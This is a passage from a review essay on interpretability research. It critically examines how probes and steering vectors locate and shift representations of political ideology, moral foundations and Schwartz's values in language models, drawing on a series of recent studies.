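The sparse autoencoder gives better evidence that partisanship has several dimensions. Tam trained one with 32,768 features, of which at most 64 could be active for any tweet, and trained a probe on those features. At layer 18 the probe's AUC was 0.911, a little below the 0.935 for a probe on the raw activations, and by the last layer the two scores had converged. Tam concludes that partisanship in the middle layers is spread over more directions than 64 features can capture.

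Tam then read the tweets that most strongly activated the ten features with the largest weights. Five had recognisable political themes, and each of these was active almost only for one party. One responded to attacks on the Biden administration over taxes, immigration and energy, one to crime and inflation, and one to abortion and guns. Another of the ten responded to angry language from both sides. The themes are Tam's own reading of 30 tweets per feature, and they are loose. Tam describes one feature as being about voting rights in the first paper and about progressive legislation in the second.

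The features look more like a set of talking points that add up to a partisan axis than like a single axis. The direction could still be useful. Political scientists often add up a voter's answers on taxes, guns and abortion to place the voter between left and right, without assuming that the voter's mind contains a single left-right scale. Tam "located" ideology in the sense of finding a weighted sum that separates the tweets of two parties, but the model may never compute that sum.

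If ideology has parts, researchers should be able to probe them separately. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, divided ideology into four parts: equality against markets, international against national interests, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. They had GPT-4o write a left-wing and a right-wing statement about each of 970 news headlines. Then they looked for a separate direction for each part in eight models.

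Hu and colleagues worry that a single left-right axis combines ideas that don't always go together, citing France's National Front, which people call far right although it supports some left-wing economic policies. In layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing idea, and the direction for authority, a right-wing one, had a similarity of 0.85. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to −0.17. The researchers say that left and right are mixed together in the model's earlier layers and separated in later ones.

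That reading may overstate the evidence from layer 8. The two directions came from a method that ignores the labels and finds the main way in which paired statements differ. It was the least accurate of the three methods tested. Left and right statements hardly differ in the early layers, so the method may have picked up a habit of GPT-4o's writing that appears in all the statements. Two directions that both capture such a habit will be similar whatever the politics of the statements.

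The comparison on new data is more convincing. A single left-right probe did well on statements like the ones it was trained on but worse on statements from two political quizzes, where the probes for the four separate parts still did well. A single axis apparently relies partly on which opinions occur together in the training texts, and makes mistakes when those combinations change.

### What happens when researchers push along it

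To see whether the models use the information that the probes found, Kim and colleagues changed the outputs of up to 96 of the best heads while the models wrote statements on nine policy issues:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the probe's weights, $\sigma$ is the usual spread of the head's outputs, and $\alpha$ ranged from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). GPT-4o rated the political slant of all 1,134 texts, after a check on a sample of 21 found that its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters, some from each party and some from neither.

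The rated slant of the texts shifted with $\alpha$ as expected, with a correlation of 0.61 for Llama-2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. At $\alpha = 20$, Llama-2 wrote that marriage should be between a man and a woman. Steering also worked on events after the model's training data ended. Given a neutral description of a 2024 law on nuclear energy, the model wrote in support of the law either way, but it cited the environment when steered left and reducing dependence on Russia and China when steered right. Steering was most reliable for immigration and abortion, and least reliable for free speech and trust in science. When $\alpha$ was above 30 or below $-30$, more than 60 percent of the texts were incoherent.

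This is the best reason to think that the direction represents more than politicians' names, since the opinions changed even though the prompts mentioned no politicians. It also shows that a probe's accuracy reveals little about whether the model uses the information the probe finds. One of Llama-2's ten most predictive heads is in layer 26, with a correlation of 0.84, but steering only the heads from layer 22 onwards had practically no effect on the slant (−0.02). Steering the earlier heads did have an effect (0.54), possibly because the content of the response is already largely fixed by the time the later layers run.

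Tam steered Llama 3.1 at layer 18. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for equitable health care when pushed left, but when pushed right it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" in an invented quotation that it attributed to a real Republican congressman. Its answers about which car to buy or how to heat a house were much the same either way. This is reassuring, because a change in partisanship shouldn't affect everything.

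But the effects were uneven. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was steered left or right. Asked about adding justices to the Supreme Court, it called the idea a "grave threat" when steered left and defended it as constitutional when steered right, the reverse of the parties' positions. Tam used 150 prompts and describes the patterns in the answers, but does not report how often steering worked.

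Ablating the direction also had uneven effects. The model then described Bernie Sanders neutrally, but it still attacked Medicare for All from the right and the repeal of Obamacare from the left. Tam offers three explanations, all of which count against ideology having a single location: the bias may be spread through the whole model, partisanship may have more dimensions than the one removed, or later layers may restore what ablation removed at layer 18.

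Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested whether Kim and colleagues' direction affects tasks other than writing opinions. In the first task, models classified 240 political statements as leaning liberal or conservative. Pushing Llama-2 to the left made it label more of them conservative, as if the whole scale had shifted, and pushing it right did the reverse. Qwen-2.5 mostly did the same. Llama-3.1 usually did the opposite, labeling more statements liberal when pushed left, but not when Zhang steered exactly 32 heads. Many of the correlations with steering strength are above 0.9 in absolute value, but each is based on seven averages, one for each strength, so they show a consistent trend but not necessarily a large one.

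In the second task, a model had to say whether a liberal or a conservative voter would choose Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Steering hardly mattered for the liberal, who nearly always chose Biden. For the conservative, steering Llama-2 to the right produced more votes for Biden, while steering had the expected effect on Llama-3.1 and little effect on Qwen-2.5. Zhang suggests that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures, with different ones behind political talk and voting. The prompt may also have left little room for change, since the word "liberal" almost determines the answer. Even so, steering a general representation of ideology to the right should not make a conservative voter more likely to choose Biden.

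Models evidently differ in how far such a direction controls them. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) treat this as a property worth measuring, which they call "ideological depth", meaning how robust and complex a model's political representations are. The direction may also apply to images. A Chicago thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), reports that a direction learned from DW-NOMINATE and text also detects political symbols in pictures, and that steering along it changes the people and the style in the images a model generates.

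Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tried the method in other languages. They used the same Llama 3.1 model as Tam, but steered along the difference between the average outputs for liberal and conservative texts. This kind of direction had done poorly at reading party from tweets, but it worked well for steering. In English, it shifted the model's answers to the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements to agree or disagree with, towards the chosen side under all 11 wordings of the instructions. This fits the point that reading and steering may call for different directions.

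The same directions, derived entirely from English texts, also shifted the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that part of the representation doesn't depend on the language. But steering also made many answers unusable. At the strength Gurgurov and colleagues used for their main English results, pushing the model left produced about one unusable answer out of 62 in English and 33 in Turkish, where there had been fewer than one before steering. Any leftward shift in Turkish is therefore measured on less than half of the questionnaire.

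## Do moral foundations and values have the structure inside models that theory predicts?

A probe for party or ideology has only one label to match, and it can do so for the wrong reasons. Some psychological theories allow a harder test because they describe several constructs and how they relate to each other. If a theory holds that loyalty and authority are closely related and that both are distinct from care, researchers can find a direction for each and check whether the directions have those relations. Five constructs give ten pairs to check, and twenty give 190. A "care" probe that detected hospitals instead might still be accurate, but its direction would be less likely to have the predicted relation to every other direction.

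Sociologists worked out this way of comparing concepts on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that programs such as word2vec assign to words according to the words that occur near them. Austin Kozlowski, Matt Taddy and James Evans used it in *The Geometry of Culture* (2019) to study the meanings of social class. To build an axis for wealth, a researcher subtracts the list for *poor* from the list for *rich*, does the same for other pairs of opposites, and averages the differences:

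$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(h(\text{pos}_j) - h(\text{neg}_j)\big).$$

The cosine between two axes measures how closely they are associated in the texts, and it is negative if they are opposed. Researchers can also train separate embeddings on the texts of different groups and compare the results. These methods are harder to apply to large language models, because each model learns from many groups at once and its activation for a word depends on the context.

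### Moral foundations and the circle of values

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, holds that moral judgement draws on at least five distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which covers purity and disgust at degradation. Care and fairness form an "individualizing" cluster because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity form a "binding" one because they hold groups together. Conservatives tend to give the binding foundations more weight than liberals do. In these terms, Lakoff's strict-father morality emphasizes authority, while his nurturing-parent morality emphasizes care.

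In Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's rival Theory of Dyadic Morality, moral judgements are based largely on perceived harm. On this view, people condemn burning a flag because they perceive it as hurting someone. Studies of people often find several correlated dimensions, which supports a position between the two theories. The two clusters are less well established than the foundations themselves. Mohammad Atari and colleagues found in 2023 that the relations among the foundations vary considerably between societies, so a model without the clusters could still resemble some human populations.

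Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values makes more detailed predictions. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), Schwartz identified ten values in 1992, such as benevolence, power and tradition, from a 56-item questionnaire completed by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. A later version of the theory has 19 values. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with those that have compatible goals next to each other and those that conflict on opposite sides. Someone who cares a lot about achievement, for example, is likely to care about power too, and less likely to put the welfare of strangers first. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) reports that this arrangement has broad support across cultures.

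### Directions for the five foundations

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the foundations in seven base models and the versions of them further trained to follow instructions. The 14 models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers started with a standard set of vignettes, one-sentence scenes in which someone does something wrong. For example, a vignette about care describes a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini wrote more in the same style, to give about 200 per foundation, plus a control set in which people break a social convention without doing anything immoral. Human raters judged the acts in the new vignettes about as wrong as those in the originals.

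The direction for a foundation is the average activation for its vignettes minus the average for the control set. Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation. This is a good test because the vignettes are a different kind of text from Reddit posts, so the directions could not reflect the habits of particular Reddit users.

They measured how far apart the scores of labelled posts and comparison posts were, in units of the typical spread within each group. In the base models this separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a separation of $d$ means that a random labelled post outscores a random comparison post with probability

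$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

which is 55 percent for 0.16 and 69 percent for 0.71, where guessing would give 50. The best result was for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B. The median across models was about 61 percent for authority, the easiest foundation to detect, and 57 percent for loyalty, the hardest. Tam's probe for party ranked a Republican tweet above a Democratic one more than 93 percent of the time, but it had learned from other tweets. The moral directions carry some information about real posts, but nobody could use them to sort posts reliably.

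These figures also come from the most favourable layer for each model and foundation. Yu and colleagues chose that layer using the Reddit posts themselves, and considered only layers where the labelled posts scored higher than the comparison posts. A direction that pointed the wrong way in 31 of 32 layers would still have entered the results with a positive score. All 35 results for the base models were positive, but this selection makes that weak evidence. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the directions pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers on average, and those for fairness and sanctity were reversed late in the network, where the separation was greatest. Further training cut the share of reversed layers in this model to 4 percent, which makes its directions more dependable.

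It is also unclear which posts Yu and colleagues compared the labelled posts with. They describe the comparison group in one place as posts without the label in question, in another as social-norm examples, and in a third as non-moral posts. If the comparison posts were not about morality, a direction for moral talk in general could have produced much of the separation between the two groups.

### Do the foundations form the two clusters?

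To see how the foundations relate to each other, Yu and colleagues also measured the separation between every pair of them. The predicted clusters did not appear:

- Sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, although the theory puts it with loyalty and authority.
- Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14.
- Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14, with separations between 0.06 and 0.27.

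Only the last of these fits the theory, and it fits too well. In the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the separation between loyalty and authority was 0.07, which corresponds to telling them apart 52 percent of the time, while the separation between sanctity and authority was 0.82, or 72 percent. Yet Yu and colleagues conclude that models divide moral content into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions". Their results fit three groups (care, sanctity, and everything else) better than five dimensions.

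They suggest that loyalty, authority and fairness are close together because training rewards compliance. That could explain why the three move closer together in some instruction-trained models. But loyalty and authority are also close in the base models, so the pattern must come at least partly from ordinary text, where people often write about soldiers, teams and bosses in similar terms.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used probes to study the same question in three smaller models. It tested six foundations, counting liberty as a third individualizing one. For each foundation, Claude wrote 40 moral sentences and 40 neutral ones that matched them in topic, length and structure. In a middle layer of the main model, OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine was about 0.265 between directions in the same predicted cluster and 0.26 between directions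 in different clusters, so the clusters made practically no difference.

The formal test could hardly have given strong evidence for the predicted split, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so any one split has a one-in-ten probability of ranking first by chance. The predicted split never ranked higher than fourth in any layer. The most stable pairing was care with sanctity, which Yu and colleagues found far apart in most of their models. Neither study found the predicted clusters, but they differ on how the foundations are arranged instead.

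### What the sparse features respond to

Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the moral directions consist of. In a sample of layers from four models, they took the ten dictionary entries closest to each direction. GPT-5.1 described each entry based on the web texts that activated it most. Human experts checked the descriptions that named a foundation and corrected about 8 percent of them.

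Some entries are close to what the theory means. For care, one responds to graphic accounts of suffering and another to emotional distress. Others have a looser connection. The entries under authority include one for company organisation charts, one for polite expert advice and one for job titles such as "assistant professor". In Moral Foundations Theory, authority means respect for legitimate leaders, not rank or expertise in general. One entry under sanctity responds to texts about immunity and drug metabolism. The researchers found no confident match for loyalty, which they attribute to the limited number of web documents they searched.

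### Does this support moral pluralism in humans?

Yu and colleagues argue that separable directions in models support the view that human morality has several distinct foundations rather than a single dimension of harm. They also caution that the arrangement of the foundations in models does not directly test the theory as an account of human moral thinking. That caution seems to apply to their separability too.

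The argument uses evidence about how people write to support a claim about how they judge. According to the harm theory, a person who finds desecration wrong sees a victim in it. The theory doesn't predict that people describe desecration, treason and bullying in the same words. Texts about churches, armies and playgrounds would have different vocabularies even if everyone who wrote them cared only about harm, and a network trained on those texts would have separable directions. The researchers also supplied the five categories when they chose the vignettes, so the method would have returned five directions regardless of how human morality is structured.

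Reblitz-Richardson found evidence that the probes can distinguish moral sentences from their neutral partners largely by wording. They could already do so in the first layers of the network, before it has done much to combine words into a meaning. In OLMo-2 1B, the lowest accuracy in any layer was 87.5 percent, although each test had only 16 sentences.

The same study found that the six moral directions are somewhat similar to one another. Their average cosine was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral contrasts, such as past and present tense, that had neutral partners of the same kind. When six non-moral concepts instead shared a single pool of neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53 because every direction pointed away from the same sentences.

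A defender of the harm theory could interpret this common part as harm, and a pluralist could interpret it as moral relevance in general. It may also be emotional intensity, which Reblitz-Richardson did not rule out. Researchers could learn more than the geometry shows by removing the direction for harm and then asking the model about acts that seem degrading but hurt no one. If the model still labelled them wrong, its judgements of sanctity would not depend on that direction. Psychologists would still need to study people to learn how people judge, because this finding would only be about the model.

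### From moral foundations to other questionnaires

Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the activations while models answered a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, they found a layer where the foundation's score rose steadily as they added more of the direction. The effects were modest. In the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest steering in the main experiment moved the average answer by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points. Steering with the ten dictionary entries instead of the full direction usually had a larger effect.

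The reported scores cover only the foundation that matched each direction. Without scores for the other four, it is hard to know whether steering a model towards care increased its agreement with care items specifically or with questionnaire items in general.

A further experiment avoids much of this problem. The researchers steered models along the difference between care and authority, gave them Schwartz's questionnaire, and scored each answer relative to the model's average. If the two theories fit together, a push towards care should raise universalism and benevolence, which concern the welfare of others, and lower tradition and conformity. Each of these four predictions held in 10 or 11 of the 14 models. Two broader scores did about as well, but they draw partly on the same answers. The result is encouraging because the direction came from vignettes about mockery and disobedience, and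 nobody adjusted it for a questionnaire about values.

Pushing a model towards care should make it describe itself as more politically liberal, but this happened in only 4 of the 14 models. The answer did not change in four others and became slightly more conservative in the remaining six. Yu and colleagues point out that a single question is a noisy measure and that training discourages models from stating political views. But four of the six models that became more conservative were base models, which have not had that training.

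### Schwartz's circle in the space of steering directions

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested the circle itself. They used a version with 20 values, so that each step around the circle is 18 degrees and the predicted similarity of two values $k$ steps apart is

$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k).$$

The similarity should be 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposite values. The researchers found a steering direction for each value from pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the value and one neutral. Most of the answers expressing a value came from arguments written by people, while a language model wrote the neutral ones. To remove anything common to all 20 directions, such as this difference in authorship, the researchers subtracted the average direction from each. They then calculated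 the rank correlation between the actual and predicted similarities of the 190 pairs of values.

They did this with seven steering methods. Four derive the direction from the difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three search for any change to the activations that makes the model prefer the right answer. The table shows how well each method's directions matched the circle and how many percentage points steering added to the share of questions where the model picked the answer expressing the value.

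| Method | Source of the direction | Qwen3.5-9B: match / gain | Llama-3.1-8B: match / gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activations, through a sparse autoencoder | 0.51 / 10.0 | 0.42 / 19.9 |
| CAA | Activations, as a simple average difference | 0.46 / 11.7 | 0.50 / 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations, applied as a rotation | 0.40 / 9.4 | 0.49 / 17.6 |
| ODESteer | Activations, applied in many small steps | 0.27 / 9.7 | 0.31 / 6.6 |
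| BiPO | Effect on the answers | 0.12 / 8.9 | 0.11 / 6.3 |
| OPT | Effect on the answers | 0.11 / 9.6 | −0.05 / 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | Effect on the answers | 0.03 / 5.5 | −0.04 / 7.5 |
| No steering | Average activation for each value | 0.22 / – | 0.24 / – |

The methods produce clearly different geometries. In Qwen, OPT steers about as well as SAS, but its directions barely resemble the circle. Evidently, many directions in a network can make it choose the benevolent answer, and only some of them are related to the directions for other values as Schwartz's theory predicts. In Llama, the trade-off is less even than Abootorabi and colleagues suggest, because three of the methods that use activations also steer two to three times as well as the rest.

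A correlation of 0.51 is a moderate match, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. Even human questionnaires reproduce the circle only approximately, so a perfect match was never likely. The reported probability of a chance result, below one in a trillion, is too low because it treats the 190 pairs as independent, although they all come from 20 directions. The correlation also varies with the set-up. For CAA in Llama-3.1-8B, it is 0.50 in the comparison of methods but 0.37 in a separate comparison of models.

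The labels may have produced part of the circle. Most of the examples came from 9,324 arguments, which had nearly three value labels each on average. People who label an argument as caring will often label it as concerned with equality too. Such an argument shifts the directions for both values the same way, whichever of the two it represents in the data. When Abootorabi and colleagues rebuilt the data so that about half of the examples had a single label, SAS's match in Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31 and CAA's from 0.46 to 0.32. The match for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12. Some of the circle remained, but the examples with several labels could still have contributed to it. Rewording all the questions and answers made much less difference.

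When the direction came from activations, steering towards one value also affected the others in roughly the order the theory predicts, with values near the target on the circle tending to gain and distant ones tending to lose. The three other methods showed little of this pattern in Qwen and a reversed one in Llama. The steering result is more persuasive than geometry alone because it concerns what the model chooses, although the test questions have the same overlapping labels.

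Larger models matched the circle better. In the Qwen3.5 family, CAA's match rose steadily from 0.25 in the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter model. Instruction training weakened the match, which fell to 0.24 in the 9-billion-parameter model.

Abootorabi and colleagues also tested the clusters of Moral Foundations Theory and, unlike the two studies of moral directions, found some support for them. With most of the activation-based methods, foundations in the same cluster had an average cosine about 0.09 to 0.10 higher than foundations in different clusters. But they used a revised list of six foundations, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality (people getting what they deserve), and they placed proportionality in the binding cluster. Six of the seven same-cluster pairs are therefore binding pairs, so a tight group of loyalty, authority and proportionality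 could produce the result by itself. That group would closely resemble the one Yu and colleagues found, which consisted of loyalty, authority and fairness.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found that the direction for a value also depends partly on how researchers get the model to express it. They collected models' answers to real users' questions, with and without an instruction to prioritise a particular value, and derived a direction from each set. The two directions for a value overlapped only partly. The part they shared reproduced the relations between values in Schwartz's theory. Adding the part unique to the instructed direction made models follow instructions more closely in general, even on unrelated tasks such as translation. So if researchers find a direction for tradition by telling a model to value tradition, that direction also partly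 represents general instruction-following.

### Liberal and conservative personas

All these comparisons assume that a model has one arrangement of concepts. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) found that the arrangement changes with the point of view a model adopts. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as an American conservative Republican, and compared the results with those from an instruction to be a helpful assistant and from no instruction. They built 33 axes from pairs of opposites, as sociologists do with word embeddings. From the 10,000 most common English words, they removed function words and the words needed for the axes, leaving 9,493. They put each remaining word into prompts, such as a request for its definition, and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt.

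With no instruction, a word's position between liberal and conservative was unrelated to its position between good and bad (correlation 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words on the liberal side tended to be on the good side (correlation 0.75). Under the conservative persona, the correlation was reversed and about as strong.

This was by far the largest change, but it need not mean that the concept of a liberal has changed, since two people can agree about what liberals believe and disagree about whether they are good. Some smaller changes are closer to what the theories predict. The conservative persona associated *hard* with *conservative* and *good*, and more closely with *strong*, which fits the priority that Lakoff's strict father model gives to strength. The liberal persona associated *collective* with *good* and *successful*, while for the conservative persona these were almost unrelated.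 Most other relations did not change. For example, *lawyer* was next to *attorney* for both personas.

The differences between the two personas were similar across eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84. They also correlated at 0.64 with the differences between two sets of word embeddings, one trained on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on conservative ones. A one-sentence instruction thus moved the models' concepts partway towards the pattern that separate training on each side's texts would produce.

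These activations come from the point where the model is about to answer in the persona's voice, so they may reflect the coming answer as much as any stored meaning. When Kozlowski and colleagues instead averaged over all the tokens after the instruction, the same pattern appeared but was about half as large. The arrangement also affects behaviour. When they steered the model along one axis, such as soft to hard, while it rated words on another, such as good to bad, each persona's own arrangement predicted the shifts in ratings better than the opposite persona's did.

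The most telling test of the idea of a fixed location used probes for truth and for moral acceptability. The researchers trained the probes on uncontroversial statements without a persona, then applied them unchanged to a model given a liberal or conservative persona. On new uncontroversial statements, the probes stayed accurate under both personas, except for one whose accuracy fell from 97 to 88 percent. On disputed questions, their readings depended on the persona. For actions that conservatives typically endorse, the median probability of being acceptable was 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe.

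The probe's direction stayed fixed, while the activations for the disputed statements moved along it. The probe had probably learned to detect what the current speaker would accept. We can't use uncontroversial statements to distinguish this from truth, because speakers of both parties accept the same ones. A probe for "strict father" could have the same flaw if it detected approval of discipline. Its readings might then change when the model switched from a conservative speaker to a liberal one describing the same father.

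People differ in how much they value tradition or equality, but Schwartz's theory holds that the order of values around the circle is the same for everyone. If a model represents values as the theory describes them, changing its persona should change which values it favours but not their order around the circle. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison of the 190 pairs under each persona.

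## Does steering a model show that the right concept was found?

A probe can read information that a network never uses. For example, a tiny network might have activations with three coordinates and an output that depends only on the first two. If the third coordinate were always 1 for Republican authors and 0 for Democratic ones, a probe could identify an author's party without error, but changing that coordinate would not affect the output.

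In real models, one sign of idle information is that a classifier trained on the activations does much better than the model. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, trained classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to spot made-up answers in a standard test set. Their best classifier was right 93.8 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the model when they asked it directly. As with Tam's tweets, the comparison is uneven, because the classifier had learned from about 12,000 labelled examples and could have picked up quirks of the test set.

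Steering can show that a model uses the information in its activations. If adding a direction to the activations makes a model write like a conservative, some later part of the computation must depend on what lies along that direction. The third coordinate of the tiny network would fail this test. Many researchers also conclude that the direction is the model's representation of the concept they had in mind. That is a much stronger claim, and most of the recent objections to steering are about it.

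### Steering more than 500 concepts

In February 2026, *Science* published *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, a broad demonstration of steering by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin. They tried 512 concepts. An MIT News article, *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, sorts these into five classes: fears (such as of marriage or buttons), kinds of expert, moods, fondness for a place (such as Boston), and personas (such as Ada Lovelace). In one example, they strengthened a "conspiracy theorist" direction and asked the model about the origins of the "Blue Marble" photograph of the Earth. It answered in the tone of a conspiracy theorist.

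*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers start with a few hundred everyday statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. In half of the prompts, they first tell the model to play a part, such as someone afraid of marriage. They record every layer's activation at one token near the end of each prompt and train a predictor $f$ to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

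The predictor is a "recursive feature machine", which can learn curved boundaries as well as straight ones. To get a direction out of it, the researchers compute

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top,$$

where $\nabla f(h_i)$ lists how much the prediction for activation $h_i$ would change if each coordinate moved slightly. The main axis of $M$ is the direction in which the predictions are most sensitive on average. The algorithm then refits the predictor, giving more weight to differences along the sensitive directions, and repeats the calculation. The final axis, scaled to length 1, is the concept's direction for that layer. To steer, the researchers add a multiple of it to every token in nearly every layer. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding and applying a concept's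 directions took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

The researchers tested the steering by asking the steered model five questions for each concept, such as what the scariest thing in the world is. GPT-4o scored each answer 1 if it fitted the concept and 0 if not. The researchers tried several steering strengths and kept the best score for each question. Davarmanesh and colleagues found an average score of 49.3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B when they used the same token as the *Science* study. The average rose to 78.2 percent when they instead chose the token in each layer with the highest attention to the instruction. The last column of the table gives the lowest score in their comparison of five ways of computing the direction and four fixed tokens.

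| Class of concept | Original token | Token chosen by attention | Lowest score in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 72.7% | 4.6% |
| Places | 20.0% | 77.9% | 6.7% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 62.7% | 12.4% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 78.6% | 8.4% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 99.0% | 49.6% |

Keeping the best of several attempts makes the scores look better than they should. The researchers used six strengths in this comparison. If a useless direction had a 5 percent chance of passing at each strength, and the attempts were independent, it would pass at least once with a probability of

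$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%.$$

The last column suggests that the actual effect is much smaller for fears and places. Some directions scored only about 5 to 7 percent under the same procedure, so lucky attempts cannot explain scores above 70 percent. For moods, even the worst combination scored about 50 percent. Moods may be easy to steer, or GPT-4o may judge them generously.

The table also shows that a failed attempt to steer proves little. A researcher who tried only the original token would have concluded that Llama-3.1-8B has no usable direction for most fears, but reading the activations two tokens earlier raised the score for fears to 74.5 percent. Davarmanesh and colleagues raised it further, to about 95 percent, by training the predictor on the amount of attention from the token to the instruction instead of on a yes-or-no label.

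They used the same attention measure to try to locate concepts in the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention to the instruction was strongest in roughly layers 5 to 20, but steering worked best when they changed all the layers they considered. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, attention for personas and places was strong in two separate regions, layers 10 to 40 and layers 65 to 75. These are the layers where the model processes an instruction to play a part. It might use different layers to recognise a fear of marriage in a story.

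Steering in the *Science* study also worked in Chinese and Hindi, according to UC San Diego. Gurgurov and colleagues had already found that political directions derived from English texts shift answers in French and Turkish. A direction that works across languages can't consist only of English vocabulary, so it is a better candidate for an abstract concept.

It is less clear which concept the direction represents. The training prompts differ in whether they instruct the model to play a part, so the direction represents the effect of that instruction, and steering reproduces the effect without it. That may be enough for "someone who is afraid of marriage". For the strict father frame, the same method would give a direction for speaking as a strict father, which might have little to do with recognising the frame in an editorial about welfare. Part of the direction might also represent a general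 readiness to follow instructions, as Han and colleagues found for values.

Another experiment by Beaglehole and colleagues avoids this problem. They gave Llama-3.1-8B customer reviews of household appliances and trained the predictor on the customers' ratings, from 1 to 5. No prompt told the model to be positive or negative. When they added the resulting direction while the model reviewed 100 other items, the ratings moved gradually from one end of the scale to the other. With enough of the direction, the model praised a student's poor homework. So a direction learned from reading opinions changed the opinions the model wrote on subjects that were not in the training data.

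### Giving money away in a dictator game

The *Science* study's concepts are mostly roles and moods. Social scientists more often want to know how a variable such as gender or age affects a decision, and Ma (2026) used steering to study this in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*. In a dictator game, one player decides how much money to give another, who has no say. Ma had Llama-3.1-8B play the dictator 1,000 times, each time with a random gender and an age between 20 and 60. The game also varied at random in whether the dictator could take money as well as give it and whether it would later meet the other player, a stranger.

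The model worked out the final amounts correctly in 571 rounds. In 200 of those it gave nothing, and in the other 371 it gave $10, which made the split equal.

For each variable $X$, Ma averaged the activations in a layer over the rounds with one value, such as "female", and subtracted the average over the rounds with the other. This gives a vector $v_X$. To separate gender from age, Ma then removed the part of the gender vector that lies along the age vector:

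$$v_{X|Z} = v_X - \frac{v_X \cdot v_Z}{\|v_Z\|^2}\, v_Z.$$

The decision has a vector too, $v_D$, which is the average activation when the model gave $10 minus the average when it gave nothing. Ma measured how far each variable's vector points along the decision vector, and added that part back to the activations $h$ in some multiple $\alpha$:

$$p_X = \frac{v_{X|Z} \cdot v_D}{\|v_D\|^2}\, v_D, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, p_X.$$

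Ma reports that such changes can substantially alter how the variables relate to the model's decisions. This is useful for someone who wants a simulated player to be more or less generous. But the result is much weaker evidence than it seems that the model has a direction for gender, because $p_X$ is always a multiple of $v_D$. In any one layer, the interventions for gender, age and meeting the stranger all push along the same line. If the multiplier were 0.02 for gender and −0.01 for age, then steering gender with $\alpha = 10$ and steering age with $\alpha = -20$ would each add exactly $0.2\,v_D$, and the model would respond identically.

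The experiment is therefore evidence for a direction that represents giving, since the other vectors only determine how much of it to add. Ma chose this design because adding the whole gender vector might also change the model's style or the reasons it gives. But those changes would help to show whether the vector represents gender. A more direct test would be to add the whole vector in rounds with a male persona and see whether the model both gives as it does with a female persona and describes itself as a woman.

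Ma distinguishes this kind of validity, which concerns the inside of the model, from whether the model behaves like people. Testing the second requires comparing the model with human players, whatever happens inside it.

### Different directions with the same effect

Even a vector that produces exactly the expected behaviour need not be the one the model uses for the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many other vectors would produce the same behaviour. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores $o$ is approximately

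$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v,$$

where the matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of every output score to every coordinate of the activation. If there is a vector $n$ for which $Jn = 0$, then

$$J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + n$ have the same effect.

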